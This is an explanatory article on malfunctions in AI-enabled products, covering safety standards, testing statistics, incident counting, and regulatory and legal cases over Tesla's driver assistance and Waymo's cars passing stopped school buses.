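# Malfunctions of AI-enabled products: unsafe behaviour, biased decisions and limits on human supervision

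## What counts as a malfunction in a product that uses AI

An AI-enabled product is a good, device or piece of software that uses a trained model for some of its functions. Unlike an ordinary program, which follows rules that somebody wrote, a trained model gets its behaviour from examples. These models now steer cars, guide surgeons' instruments, rank job applicants, match faces against watchlists and talk to children through toys.

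A malfunction is behaviour that departs from what the maker intends the product to do, or from what people can reasonably expect of it, when nobody is misusing it on purpose. Examples include a car braking hard for a shadow and hiring software scoring equally good applicants differently because of their age. A chatbot that writes a convincing scam letter at a fraudster's request is not malfunctioning, however bad the result, because the fraudster is misusing it on purpose.

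### Faults and performance limitations

Some malfunctions come from a fault, meaning that a component or program does not meet its specification. For example, a smoke alarm with a corroded battery contact has a fault, and replacing the contact fixes it. Other malfunctions come from a performance limitation, meaning that every part meets its specification but the product encounters a situation it cannot handle.

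In 2014 Nest Labs, a maker of household electronics, recalled a smoke and carbon monoxide detector that owners could silence by waving a hand at it. According to *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), the company's own tests showed that the sensor could sometimes switch the alarm off when nobody meant it to. The device wasn't broken, but no sensor can tell every wave from every other movement, and the detector had no second mechanism to catch the mistake.

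Engineers use separate standards for unsafe behaviour caused by a fault and unsafe behaviour that occurs when every part works, because the remedies differ. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262, its adaptation for road vehicles, cover functional safety, the discipline of keeping equipment safe when part of it fails. Engineers estimate how often a component will fail, add diagnostics that detect the failure, duplicate the component and check the software against its specification. These methods address faults inside the machine. Two working cameras mounted side by side can still lose the same pedestrian in fog, while their diagnostics correctly report no fault.

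ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", directs engineers towards driving situations, such as fog, that expose a weakness. It also covers misuse that a maker could have foreseen. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a study of the sensors a car uses to observe its surroundings, divides sensor failures between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It places a light detector that loses sensitivity and firmware that crashes under ISO 26262, and dirt on a radar cover and airborne particles that scatter a laser pulse under ISO 21448. Some failures belong partly to both, such as a cracked lens that lets moisture condense behind it.

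The split matters most for learned components, because a good rating under one standard is little evidence of how a component would fare under the other. ISO 26262 grades components by the severity of a possible accident, the driver's exposure to it and the chance of controlling it. Components in the lowest grade need only ordinary quality management. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that a perception module in that grade can still create a hazard by misidentifying an object on the road, even when no hardware has failed.

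Having two frameworks also has drawbacks. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the extra work of keeping them consistent and identifies a more serious gap. For highly automated cars, ISO 21448 suggests that makers break down a numerical limit on risk for the whole vehicle into performance that they can verify for each component, but it is vague about how to do this.

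### Why trained models fail differently

Programmers can check a rule they write against its specification, but a trained model has no complete specification. Nobody can describe what a pedestrian looks like in every coat, posture and light, so developers use training examples in place of a definition, and testers can only sample the model's behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a research review that governments initiated after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, describes the inner workings of large general-purpose models as "largely inscrutable", even to their developers.

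Without a specification, it is hard to guess which differences will matter. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, describes a test of whether language models can separate knowledge from belief. The accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, fell from 98.2% to 64.4% when a false statement appeared as something the user believed. Models performed well when the text attributed the same false belief to somebody else, a distinction few testers would have thought to check beforehand.

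Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a model and the data it processes in use. Image classifiers lose accuracy when the lighting or the pose of an object changes. Raji and colleagues also cite a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which the health-software company Epic supplied to hundreds of hospitals. Outside researchers found that, although the program worked as it had before, its risk estimates matched patients' outcomes poorly in hospital settings other than those where it was developed, because the patients were different.

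A related weakness is reliance on accidental cues. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. A model trained on those images can score well by recognising which ones came from the portable machine and ignoring the lungs. Its score will stay high on any test set from the same hospital, because the same cue appears in the test data, but will drop sharply at a hospital that uses its machines differently. A high test score therefore does not by itself show that the model learned the intended feature.

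Errors of this kind also have no visible sign. A wrong classification has the same form as a right one, whereas a cut wire produces no signal and a crashed program stops. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that fabricated answers have generally become less likely, but even leading models still give confident wrong answers at significant rates. Raji and colleagues describe a Google search feature, built on a language model, that handled negation badly. When someone asked what to do during a seizure, it returned a list of things *not* to do, laid out like any other answer.

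### False alarms, misses and human supervisors

A false positive is an alarm or match that should not have occurred, and a false negative is the absence of one that should have. In most systems that sort cases, the maker or operator sets a threshold, and moving it reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In the Nest detector, a false positive in the gesture sensor, which detected a wave that nobody made, could cause a false negative in the alarm.

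The harm an error does depends on who bears it. Michigan's MIDAS system wrongly flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment-benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. In Britain in 2015, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had sent a stand-in to sit their English exam. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the Home Office began to cancel visas. Experts for the two sides disputed the method's accuracy, with estimates of its error rate ranging from 1% to 30%. If those rates apply to the roughly 33,900 tests classed as invalid, between about 340 and 10,200 accusations were false. About 12,500 people appealed their immigration decisions and 3,600 won, though only a fraction of them did so by disproving the charge of cheating.

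A common safeguard is human oversight, in which a person monitors the system and can correct, overrule or stop it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it, works against this safeguard. People may act on wrong advice or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. According to Bengio and colleagues, the strength of this bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

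Even a sceptical supervisor needs information to judge an AI product's output. The product is opaque when a person cannot tell from what they see how an output arose or whether to trust it. Opacity has three sources, which need different remedies.

Secrecy about how a product makes decisions is one kind of malfunction. In 2011 Idaho set out to build a formula to cap Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. When recipients reported sudden deep cuts, the American Civil Liberties Union asked how the state calculated the amounts and learned only that the method was a trade secret. A class action forced disclosure, which revealed that the formula's developers had discarded two-thirds of their historical records because of data-entry errors and nonsensical entries, and had built the formula on the rest. Stanford HAI reports that the average score of large-model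 developers on an index of how much they disclose fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

Lack of expertise can make a system opaque even to the officials who run it. According to one account of the case, the Idaho staff who reviewed appeals regarded questioning the result as "beyond my authority and my expertise". The Home Office also had nobody who could validate the voice-recognition results it was using to cancel visas. Training or an independent expert can provide the missing expertise, but a court order cannot.

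A large neural network is also difficult to explain because it computes its output from millions or billions of numbers. Even an expert with full access to them may be unable to say why it gave one answer and not another. Outsiders could criticise Idaho's formula as soon as they saw it, but with a large model they would first have to research how it works, and the *International AI Safety Report* called the techniques for explaining individual outputs "severely limited".

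### How much testing shows that failures are rare

If nobody can check a model's reasoning, the alternative is to run it and count failures. Statistics sets a floor on how much running that takes. Suppose a product fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

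(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This result, called the rule of three, means that the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* failure-free trials. Three hundred failure-free trials show only that the rate is probably below 1%.

The same reasoning applies to hours of operation. Safety integrity targets for industrial machinery lie in the range of one failure per million hours. Showing a failure rate below that takes about three million failure-free hours, the value of *n* at which 3/*n* equals one in a million. This would take one machine running day and night about 342 years, or a hundred machines nearly three and a half years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

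The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that the test hours resemble the hours of use, which may not hold under distribution shift. Driving without failures on dry motorways puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for dry motorways. The calculation further assumes that the product stays the same. After an update that changes the model, the old test hours count only to the extent that someone can argue that the new version behaves like the old one.

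### How researchers have classified malfunctions

In their 2022 paper, Raji and colleagues dispute an assumption they found among both critics and sellers of AI, that the products work and debate can move straight on to fairness or the dangers of excessive power. They started with a repository of more than 800 incidents and controversies crowdsourced from journalism professionals. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a product presented as AI or as data-driven had done harm by failing, and tagged these repeatedly until the categories stopped changing.

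| Group | Kinds of failure within it | One of their cases |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually or practically impossible | Inferring "criminality" from a face |
| Engineering failures | Design, implementation, missing safety features | Idaho's benefit formula |
| Post-deployment failures | Poor robustness, attacks, unanticipated interactions | The search answer about seizures |
| Communication failures | Falsified, overstated or misrepresented capabilities | ScaleFactor's "AI" bookkeeping, much of which accountants did by hand |

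Unlike the safety standards, the scheme has a category for products that no repair could make work. However, not all the systems in it used machine learning, and deliberate attacks are not malfunctions in the sense used here. Some tasks that were once impossible have also become more feasible. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) reprinted the taxonomy and noted that language models, once unable to deal with events after their training, had improved at this when developers let them retrieve information from databases.

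That 2024 document was the interim edition of the International AI Safety Reports, which cover general-purpose AI and sort its risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its malfunctions category included product functionality issues, bias and underrepresentation, and loss of control, where people can no longer constrain an AI system. It attributed functionality issues largely to confusion about what a model can do. The 2025 edition kept bias and loss of control but replaced "product functionality" with "reliability", which shifted the emphasis from buyers' misunderstandings to the system's wrong answers.

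In the 2026 edition, only reliability and loss of control remain in the malfunctions category. Bengio and colleagues now list fabricated content, basic reasoning failures and failures on unfamiliar inputs, and they add errors in using tools and poor coordination between AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. They explain in a footnote that they left out bias, along with privacy, copyright and environmental harm, because the edition covers only risks arising at the frontier of AI capabilities. This change in scope does not suggest that a hiring tool that discriminates no longer counts as malfunctioning.

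### What incident counts measure

The most widely quoted count comes from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Stanford HAI gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, against fewer than 100 a year until 2022. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites 149 for 2023 from the same series. Human editors check each submission to the database. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that gathers incidents automatically from news in many languages. It recorded 435 in January 2026 alone, more than the database did in all of 2025. This difference has more to do with how the two gather cases than with AI itself.

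An event enters either count only if someone recognises the harm as an AI failure and reports it, the database picks up the report, and the case fits the database's definition. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that biases at these stages multiply. A fatal driverless-car crash that a regulator investigates will almost certainly be recorded, while a case of algorithmic bias that surfaces only in litigation has a moderate chance. Databases that depend on the media also overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) acknowledges of its own data. Harms that build up slowly, such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot, seldom produce an event for anyone to report, and *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, says it probably undercounts them. The same study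 also warns of overcounting, because one product can generate many incidents and repositories may record related events separately.

Williams and Scurrell call the published totals "severe underestimates". The totals are probably too low, but the trend is still hard to read because the size of the undercount is unknown and changes over time. Public attention to AI brings in more reports, while failures of a technology that has become routine may attract less coverage, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) observes in a proposal for insuring AI systems.

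Risk is harm per unit of use, but the databases count only the harm. Reported incidents rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, the share of American workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30% to 46% in the first half of 2025, an increase of about the same proportion. If use in general grew at that pace, the risk per use may have stayed flat or even fallen, but the counts alone are not enough to tell. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes borrowing methods from epidemiology to estimate exposure separately for each kind of system, identify surges of attention from search trends, and correct for the lag between an event and its report, which can run from days to months.

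## Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Tesla sells two driver-assistance systems that steer and brake, but the driver must watch for mistakes and be ready to take over at any moment. Autopilot, the older one, keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also turns at junctions, stops at lights and follows a route through a city. Since 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has been investigating whether FSD warns drivers in time when its cameras no longer have a clear view of the road.

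### Who does what at each level of automation

SAE International, an engineering association, divides driving automation into six levels. The definitions below follow NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which governs crash reporting.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained automation | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both at once | Drives, with continuous attention |
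| 2 | Steers and controls speed together in some circumstances | Drives, with continuous attention |
| 3 | Does all the driving in some circumstances | Takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving within a limited domain | Rides as a passenger within that domain |
| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | Rides as a passenger |

A car's automation level depends on how tasks are divided between the driver and the car, however well the software drives. A Level 2 car can go for hours without needing a correction, but its driver must still notice when something goes wrong. At Level 3, the car must instead detect when it reaches its limits and prompt the driver to take over. Autopilot and FSD are both Level 2, so their drivers must catch a failure even if no warning appears.

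Drivers find it hard to keep watching for long when the car makes few mistakes, and people who supervise reliable machines in other jobs also lose attention. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, has recommended "promoting driver engagement by design" and capping the speed of driver-assistance systems according to what they can handle.

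### How the warning fails

Tesla's cars used to combine cameras with a forward-facing radar. Radar gives a coarse picture, but its radio waves pass through fog and dust far better than visible light. In 2021 Tesla began to remove the radar and rely on cameras alone. According to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), Tesla engineers had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and chief executive Elon Musk overruled them. Musk later conceded in a private message that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but said no satisfactory radar was available.

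With the change, Tesla introduced a degradation detector, software meant to recognise when the cameras' view is too poor and alert the driver. Engineers also use this kind of self-monitoring in industrial robots. NHTSA's questions to Tesla about training data and classification thresholds indicate that the detector is at least partly a trained model and has the weaknesses of such models.

The failure that NHTSA is investigating begins when low sun shines into a camera lens or when fog or dust scatters the light. Glare pushes parts of the image to maximum brightness, which erases their detail, and fog reduces the contrast between a vehicle and its background. No component has broken, so this is a performance limitation. The driving software then loses track of the vehicle ahead or never detects it. The system meant to detect poor visibility misses the problem, perhaps because an obscured road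 can look like an empty one. The car keeps going, and the driver gets an alert immediately before the crash or none at all.

A late alert is of little use. Suppose a driver at 60 mph takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, slowing by 7 metres per second every second. The car travels about 40 metres before the brakes act and another 51 before it stops, taking 5.3 seconds in all. If the alert comes two seconds before the car would reach a stationary vehicle, the driver has only half a second to brake.

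Tesla could make the detector more sensitive, but that would cause more false alarms and needless slowing. Drivers who get frequent false alarms also learn to ignore real ones. In its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked which updates since April 2023 had reduced false positives in poor visibility, and whether they had changed the rate of misses. It also asked why Tesla in 2024 changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A silent yellow message makes false alarms less annoying, but a driver squinting into the sun may not notice a real warning.

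### The defect investigation

NHTSA starts a defect investigation with a preliminary evaluation, in which its staff collect crash reports, complaints and answers from the manufacturer. If they still have concerns, they open an engineering analysis to study the design and the crashes more closely. NHTSA then closes the case or presses for a recall, the manufacturer's formal remedy for a safety defect, which for software is often a remote update. Opening a preliminary evaluation or an engineering analysis does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect. NHTSA also examines individual crashes. Since 2016, it has opened nearly 50 of these special investigations into Teslas that may have been using driver assistance, with about two dozen deaths reported, according to Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*.

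NHTSA opened PE24031, its preliminary evaluation of FSD in poor visibility, on 17 October 2024. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, a Tesla killed a pedestrian. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles and described the problem broadly, as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

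On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering about 3.2 million vehicles. By then it had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and had narrowed the alleged defect to the detector and its warnings. It also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026).

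Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the detector the next day. The seven-month gap does not by itself show that Tesla broke the reporting rules, because the deadline runs from the day a manufacturer learns of a crash. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. This does not mean the update would have prevented those three, and by Tesla's analysis it would not have changed the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it, but the agency wrote that the available data raised concerns about the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated".

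Tesla also said in April 2025 that its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Reading a sensor's raw values can recover detail that image processing discards, but not detail from a part of the sensor that has reached its maximum, or light that fog scattered before it reached the lens. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the tests behind the claim and a list of the cars that can use the capability.

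The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. The risk is hard to estimate because crashes are probably missing from the count and there are no figures for how far Teslas drove on FSD in glare, fog or dust. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would give a crash rate for FSD overall but not for poor visibility.

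The information request, dated 2 July 2026, contains 24 numbered items. One concerns an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla handed over during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA considers the document relevant to how Tesla understood the limits of a camera-only system, and requests the related emails, meeting notes and test records. The title alone does not show what Tesla's engineers knew or when.

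Investigators also asked Tesla how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view and the software recognising it, between recognition and the alert, and between the alert and FSD switching itself off. With those figures, they could tell whether the detector is slow to recognise fog or the interface is slow to pass the information on. The remedies would differ, since a new alert cannot help if the detector never triggers it.

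NHTSA also listed 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asked whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, a user asked whether texting was possible while FSD drove, and Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Such statements are relevant to a warning defect because a driver who believes them will be slower to take over in fog. Tesla had until 12 August to answer or face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

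In October 2025 NHTSA opened a separate preliminary evaluation of FSD's compliance with traffic law. It covers about 2.88 million vehicles and concerns cars that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes, according to 新浪网's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* also mentions stop signs. Mistakes like these can happen in clear weather, when there is no reduced visibility for the degradation detector to detect, so the driver's first cue may be that the car is not slowing down.

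### Benavides v. Tesla

NHTSA decides whether a whole fleet needs a remedy, but a jury can decide who pays for a single crash, as happened after one in Florida on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (凤凰网, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026). The case raised the same problem of a driver who was not watching when the automation failed to stop, although fog and glare were not at issue.

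Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because it had instructed drivers to keep watching the road, he knew he was responsible, and he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. It also said that no car at the time could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for highways without junctions but let drivers use it on other roads, monitored their attention poorly, and encouraged them to trust the system too much.

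Tesla and the plaintiffs disagree about what a warning achieves. Tesla argues that a driver who accepts the job of watching and then looks for a phone is responsible for the crash, and that holding the manufacturer liable would discourage features that prevent other crashes. The plaintiffs argue that the driver's lapse was predictable because Autopilot makes watching tedious, and that Tesla could have limited the damage by restricting where it works. The plaintiffs' argument is stronger where a cheap design change would have helped. It does not answer Tesla's point about the accelerator, because a safeguard may not change the outcome if the driver overrides it. The two views are partly compatible, since American courts can divide fault between a careless driver and the maker of a defective product.

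The jury did so in August 2025, assigning 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee. Tesla's share of compensatory damages, which cover the victims' losses, was about $43 million, implying total losses of about $130 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish conduct and deter its repetition, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

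Jurors could decide whether Autopilot's design was defective, whether Tesla's warnings were adequate and whether either failing contributed to the crash. They did not have to identify the computation that went wrong, or say whether the weak monitoring or the lack of road restrictions influenced them more. They could not rule on FSD or later versions of Autopilot, or order Tesla to change either. The 33% is a share of responsibility, not the probability that the software caused the crash.

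In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and the case went to a federal appeals court. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief on 9 July asking the court to reverse the judgment, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. They argue that excessive awards deter useful innovation and that the trial court failed to apply Florida's statutory cap. If the cap is based on the $43 million in compensatory damages that Tesla owes, punitive damages would fall to about $129 million and the total to about $172 million. If it is based on the full $130 million in losses, the $200 million in punitive damages is already under the limit.

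Other cases have settled before reaching a jury. In February 2023 a Model S travelling on Autopilot at about 70 mph hit a fire engine parked across a California interstate, killing the car's driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, and badly injuring his brother. In May 2025 the judge let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation proceed and called the name "Autopilot" misleading. Tesla settled on confidential terms in September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). In June that year it had settled a case over a pedestrian's death involving FSD. Tesla had dropped the Autopilot name in the United States that February, under legal pressure from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, CNBC reported.

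### What a report of "engaged" proves

Most of what the public knows about these crashes comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021 and last amended in 2025. Manufacturers must report a crash on a public road if a Level 2 system was engaged at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it, and if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. They must do so within five days of learning of the crash. The rules for Levels 3 to 5 are stricter and cover some crashes that only damage property.

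The order defines "engaged" broadly enough to include an attempt to turn the system on that the car rejected or the driver abandoned. A report with this label therefore shows only that driver assistance was on, or that someone tried to turn it on, shortly before or during the crash. The software may not have been controlling the car at impact, and even if it was, it may not have caused the crash.

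On 19 June 2026, a Model 3 left the road in Katy, Texas, and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. Fortune (2026) reported that the driver told police the self-driving software was on. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report, confirms that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (FSD), but also records that he overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed.

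*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two other crashes, in Florida and Arizona in October 2025. In each, a Model 3 stopped in a live freeway lane. Other vehicles hit the cars from behind, and both drivers died. Tesla's reports give the speed as 0 mph and list driver assistance as verified engaged, but that label does not explain why the cars stopped. The software may have braked for something that was not there or because the driver had become unresponsive, or the driver may have braked. Choosing between these explanations requires the car's data, and Tesla withheld the account of what happened.

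Manufacturers may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the crash narrative. Electrek, a news site openly critical of Tesla, found in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla redacts the narrative in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Tesla says disclosure would harm it financially. Trade secrets are a plausible reason to withhold some technical details, but they hardly justify redacting nearly every narrative. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that researchers and the public need these accounts to understand how crashes occur.

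Electrek works around the redactions by matching each crash's place, time and vehicle to local news. By 15 October 2026 it had matched nine fatal crashes that the police or press had described without mentioning driver assistance. Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported further cases in November in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. The method can identify a crash with some confidence but reveals little about its cause. In Batavia, Illinois, a Model Y turned left across the path of a pickup, and Electrek inferred that FSD was running because basic Autopilot cannot make such a turn. It acknowledged that this did not mean FSD was at fault.

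Reports filed under the order cannot be used to rank manufacturers either. Tesla files roughly 85% of the Level 2 reports, nearly 4,000 in all, but its cars also send crash data to the company automatically. A manufacturer whose cars do not do this may never hear of a crash unless the owner reports it. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that manufacturers need not submit the number of cars they have on the road or the distance those cars travel, so crash rates cannot be calculated from the reports. The NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require automatic crash notification in all new cars capable of Level 2, which would reduce the imbalance between manufacturers but not provide the missing mileage.

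### Tesla's safety statistics

Tesla knows the mileage and publishes its own crash rates. Hareyan reported that Tesla's figure for the third quarter of 2025 was one crash per 6.36 million miles on Autopilot, against a US average of one per 702,000 miles, which makes Autopilot look nine times as safe. For FSD, Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one per 5.3 million.

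If crashes are independent, random variation in a count of 830 is only about 7% either way at 95% confidence, which would put the rate between one crash per 5.0 million miles and one per 5.7 million. The objections concern what Tesla counts and what it compares the count with, rather than chance.

In a letter to NHTSA based largely on a Reuters investigation, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal set out several mismatches in Tesla's crash comparison (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Tesla counted crashes of its own cars in which an airbag deployed, but compared them with federal figures for crashes after which a vehicle was towed, a broader category that includes many milder crashes. If twice as many crashes lead to a tow as to an airbag deployment, Tesla's cars will appear to crash half as often as other cars that are equally safe. Federal data on airbag crashes were available for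 a closer comparison.

The average American car is also much older than the average Tesla. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, notes that Tesla puts the age of cars in its US average at more than 12 years. Newer cars of many makes have automatic emergency braking and other aids that prevent crashes whether or not a computer is steering. Comparing Teslas driven with and without Autopilot removes most of this difference. Those driven without it had one crash per 993,000 miles in the same quarter, which cuts Autopilot's apparent advantage from nine times to about six.

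That comparison still mixes different roads. Electrek's *Tesla’s own data confirms Autopilot safety regressed in 2025* (2025) lists road type among the flaws in the Autopilot figures, since drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. If people crashed once per 2 million miles on highways and once per 500,000 miles in towns, and drove equally far on both, they would average one crash per 800,000 miles. A system they used only on highways would look 2.5 times as safe as that average, even if it didn't prevent any crashes.

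Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was active at impact or within the five seconds before it, whereas the federal order uses 30 seconds. At 70 mph a car travels about 160 metres in five seconds and 940 metres in 30. A driver who takes over from a dangerous manoeuvre and crashes six seconds later would not appear in Tesla's FSD figures. But a longer window also counts crashes that the driver caused after taking over. Severe crashes can also go unrecorded, because Tesla's automatic system receives no data if the impact destroys the car's communications.

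Even perfect crash statistics would measure the driver and the software together. When a driver brakes because FSD has missed a car in the fog, the software has failed but the statistics show no crash. A low crash rate is therefore good evidence about supervised use with Tesla's current drivers, but weak evidence about how often they have to correct the software. The crash rates of driverless cars do not have this ambiguity. Drivers may also turn FSD off when the weather worsens, which would leave the most difficult driving out of its record.

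Tesla has since assembled more data for European regulators, who are considering whether to approve FSD across the European Union. According to EVWire, the main dataset covers about 70,000 users in five countries and compares collision rates on European roads, so it does not rely on the American baseline. Tesla collected the data between 10 April and 24 August 2026, and it therefore leaves out late autumn and winter, when fog and low sun are most common in northern Europe.

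## Waymo's driverless cars and stopped school buses

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs taxis with a Level 4 automated driving system and no driver, whereas Tesla's systems depend on a driver who watches the road. When Waymo's software cannot resolve a situation, it can request remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice. According to the NTSB, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, causing minor injuries, and a remote worker in Michigan then called the emergency services and gave the car directions to the kerb.

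American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on a hinged arm, which the bus driver extends while children get on or off. In Texas, drivers who approach a bus showing these signals must stop and stay stopped. Since September 2025, Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to do this, even after an update meant to correct the problem.

### The incident of 12 January 2026

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the road was dry, the weather was clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

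Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo's software sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove by on the Waymo's right. A worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

The car behaved correctly until the worker replied. It stopped, and its software sent the worker the right question. The worker answered this simple factual question wrongly, and the car moved off. The NTSB has not explained the worker's error. The video may have been poor or late, the worker may have misread the question, or the worker may have seen other cars driving past and concluded that the bus was not loading. Better video would help only with the first of these problems, and clearer wording only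 with the second.

The software also failed. It needed help to recognise flashing lights and two extended stop arms in clear daylight, and then followed a worker's one-word reply while those signals were still displayed. Waiting at a bus delays the car by about a minute, while driving past could kill a child. Waymo could therefore keep the car stopped whenever the software is in doubt, and require more than one worker's reply before it moves, such as a second worker's agreement or a check that the arms have folded back.

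Even very accurate remote workers would allow some violations if the cars sent them enough questions. Suppose Waymo's cars sent 10,000 questions about school buses in a year and workers answered 99.8% of them correctly. If each wrong answer released a car, 20 violations would result. Forty days before the Austin incident, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo what part remote assistance played at school buses, and by what criteria the software or a worker could let a car proceed. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how driverless-car companies use these workers.

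### How an update caused the violations

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the original problem to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo's cars have features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. After the change, although the sensors had not failed, a car waiting for a stopped school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path.

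The first incident that Waymo attributes to this behaviour took place on 22 September. That day in Atlanta, a Waymo approached a stopped bus from a side street, stopped, then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. A news report of that incident led NHTSA to open a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. In its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency judged it highly likely that there had been other such incidents, since the fleet was covering about two million miles a week.

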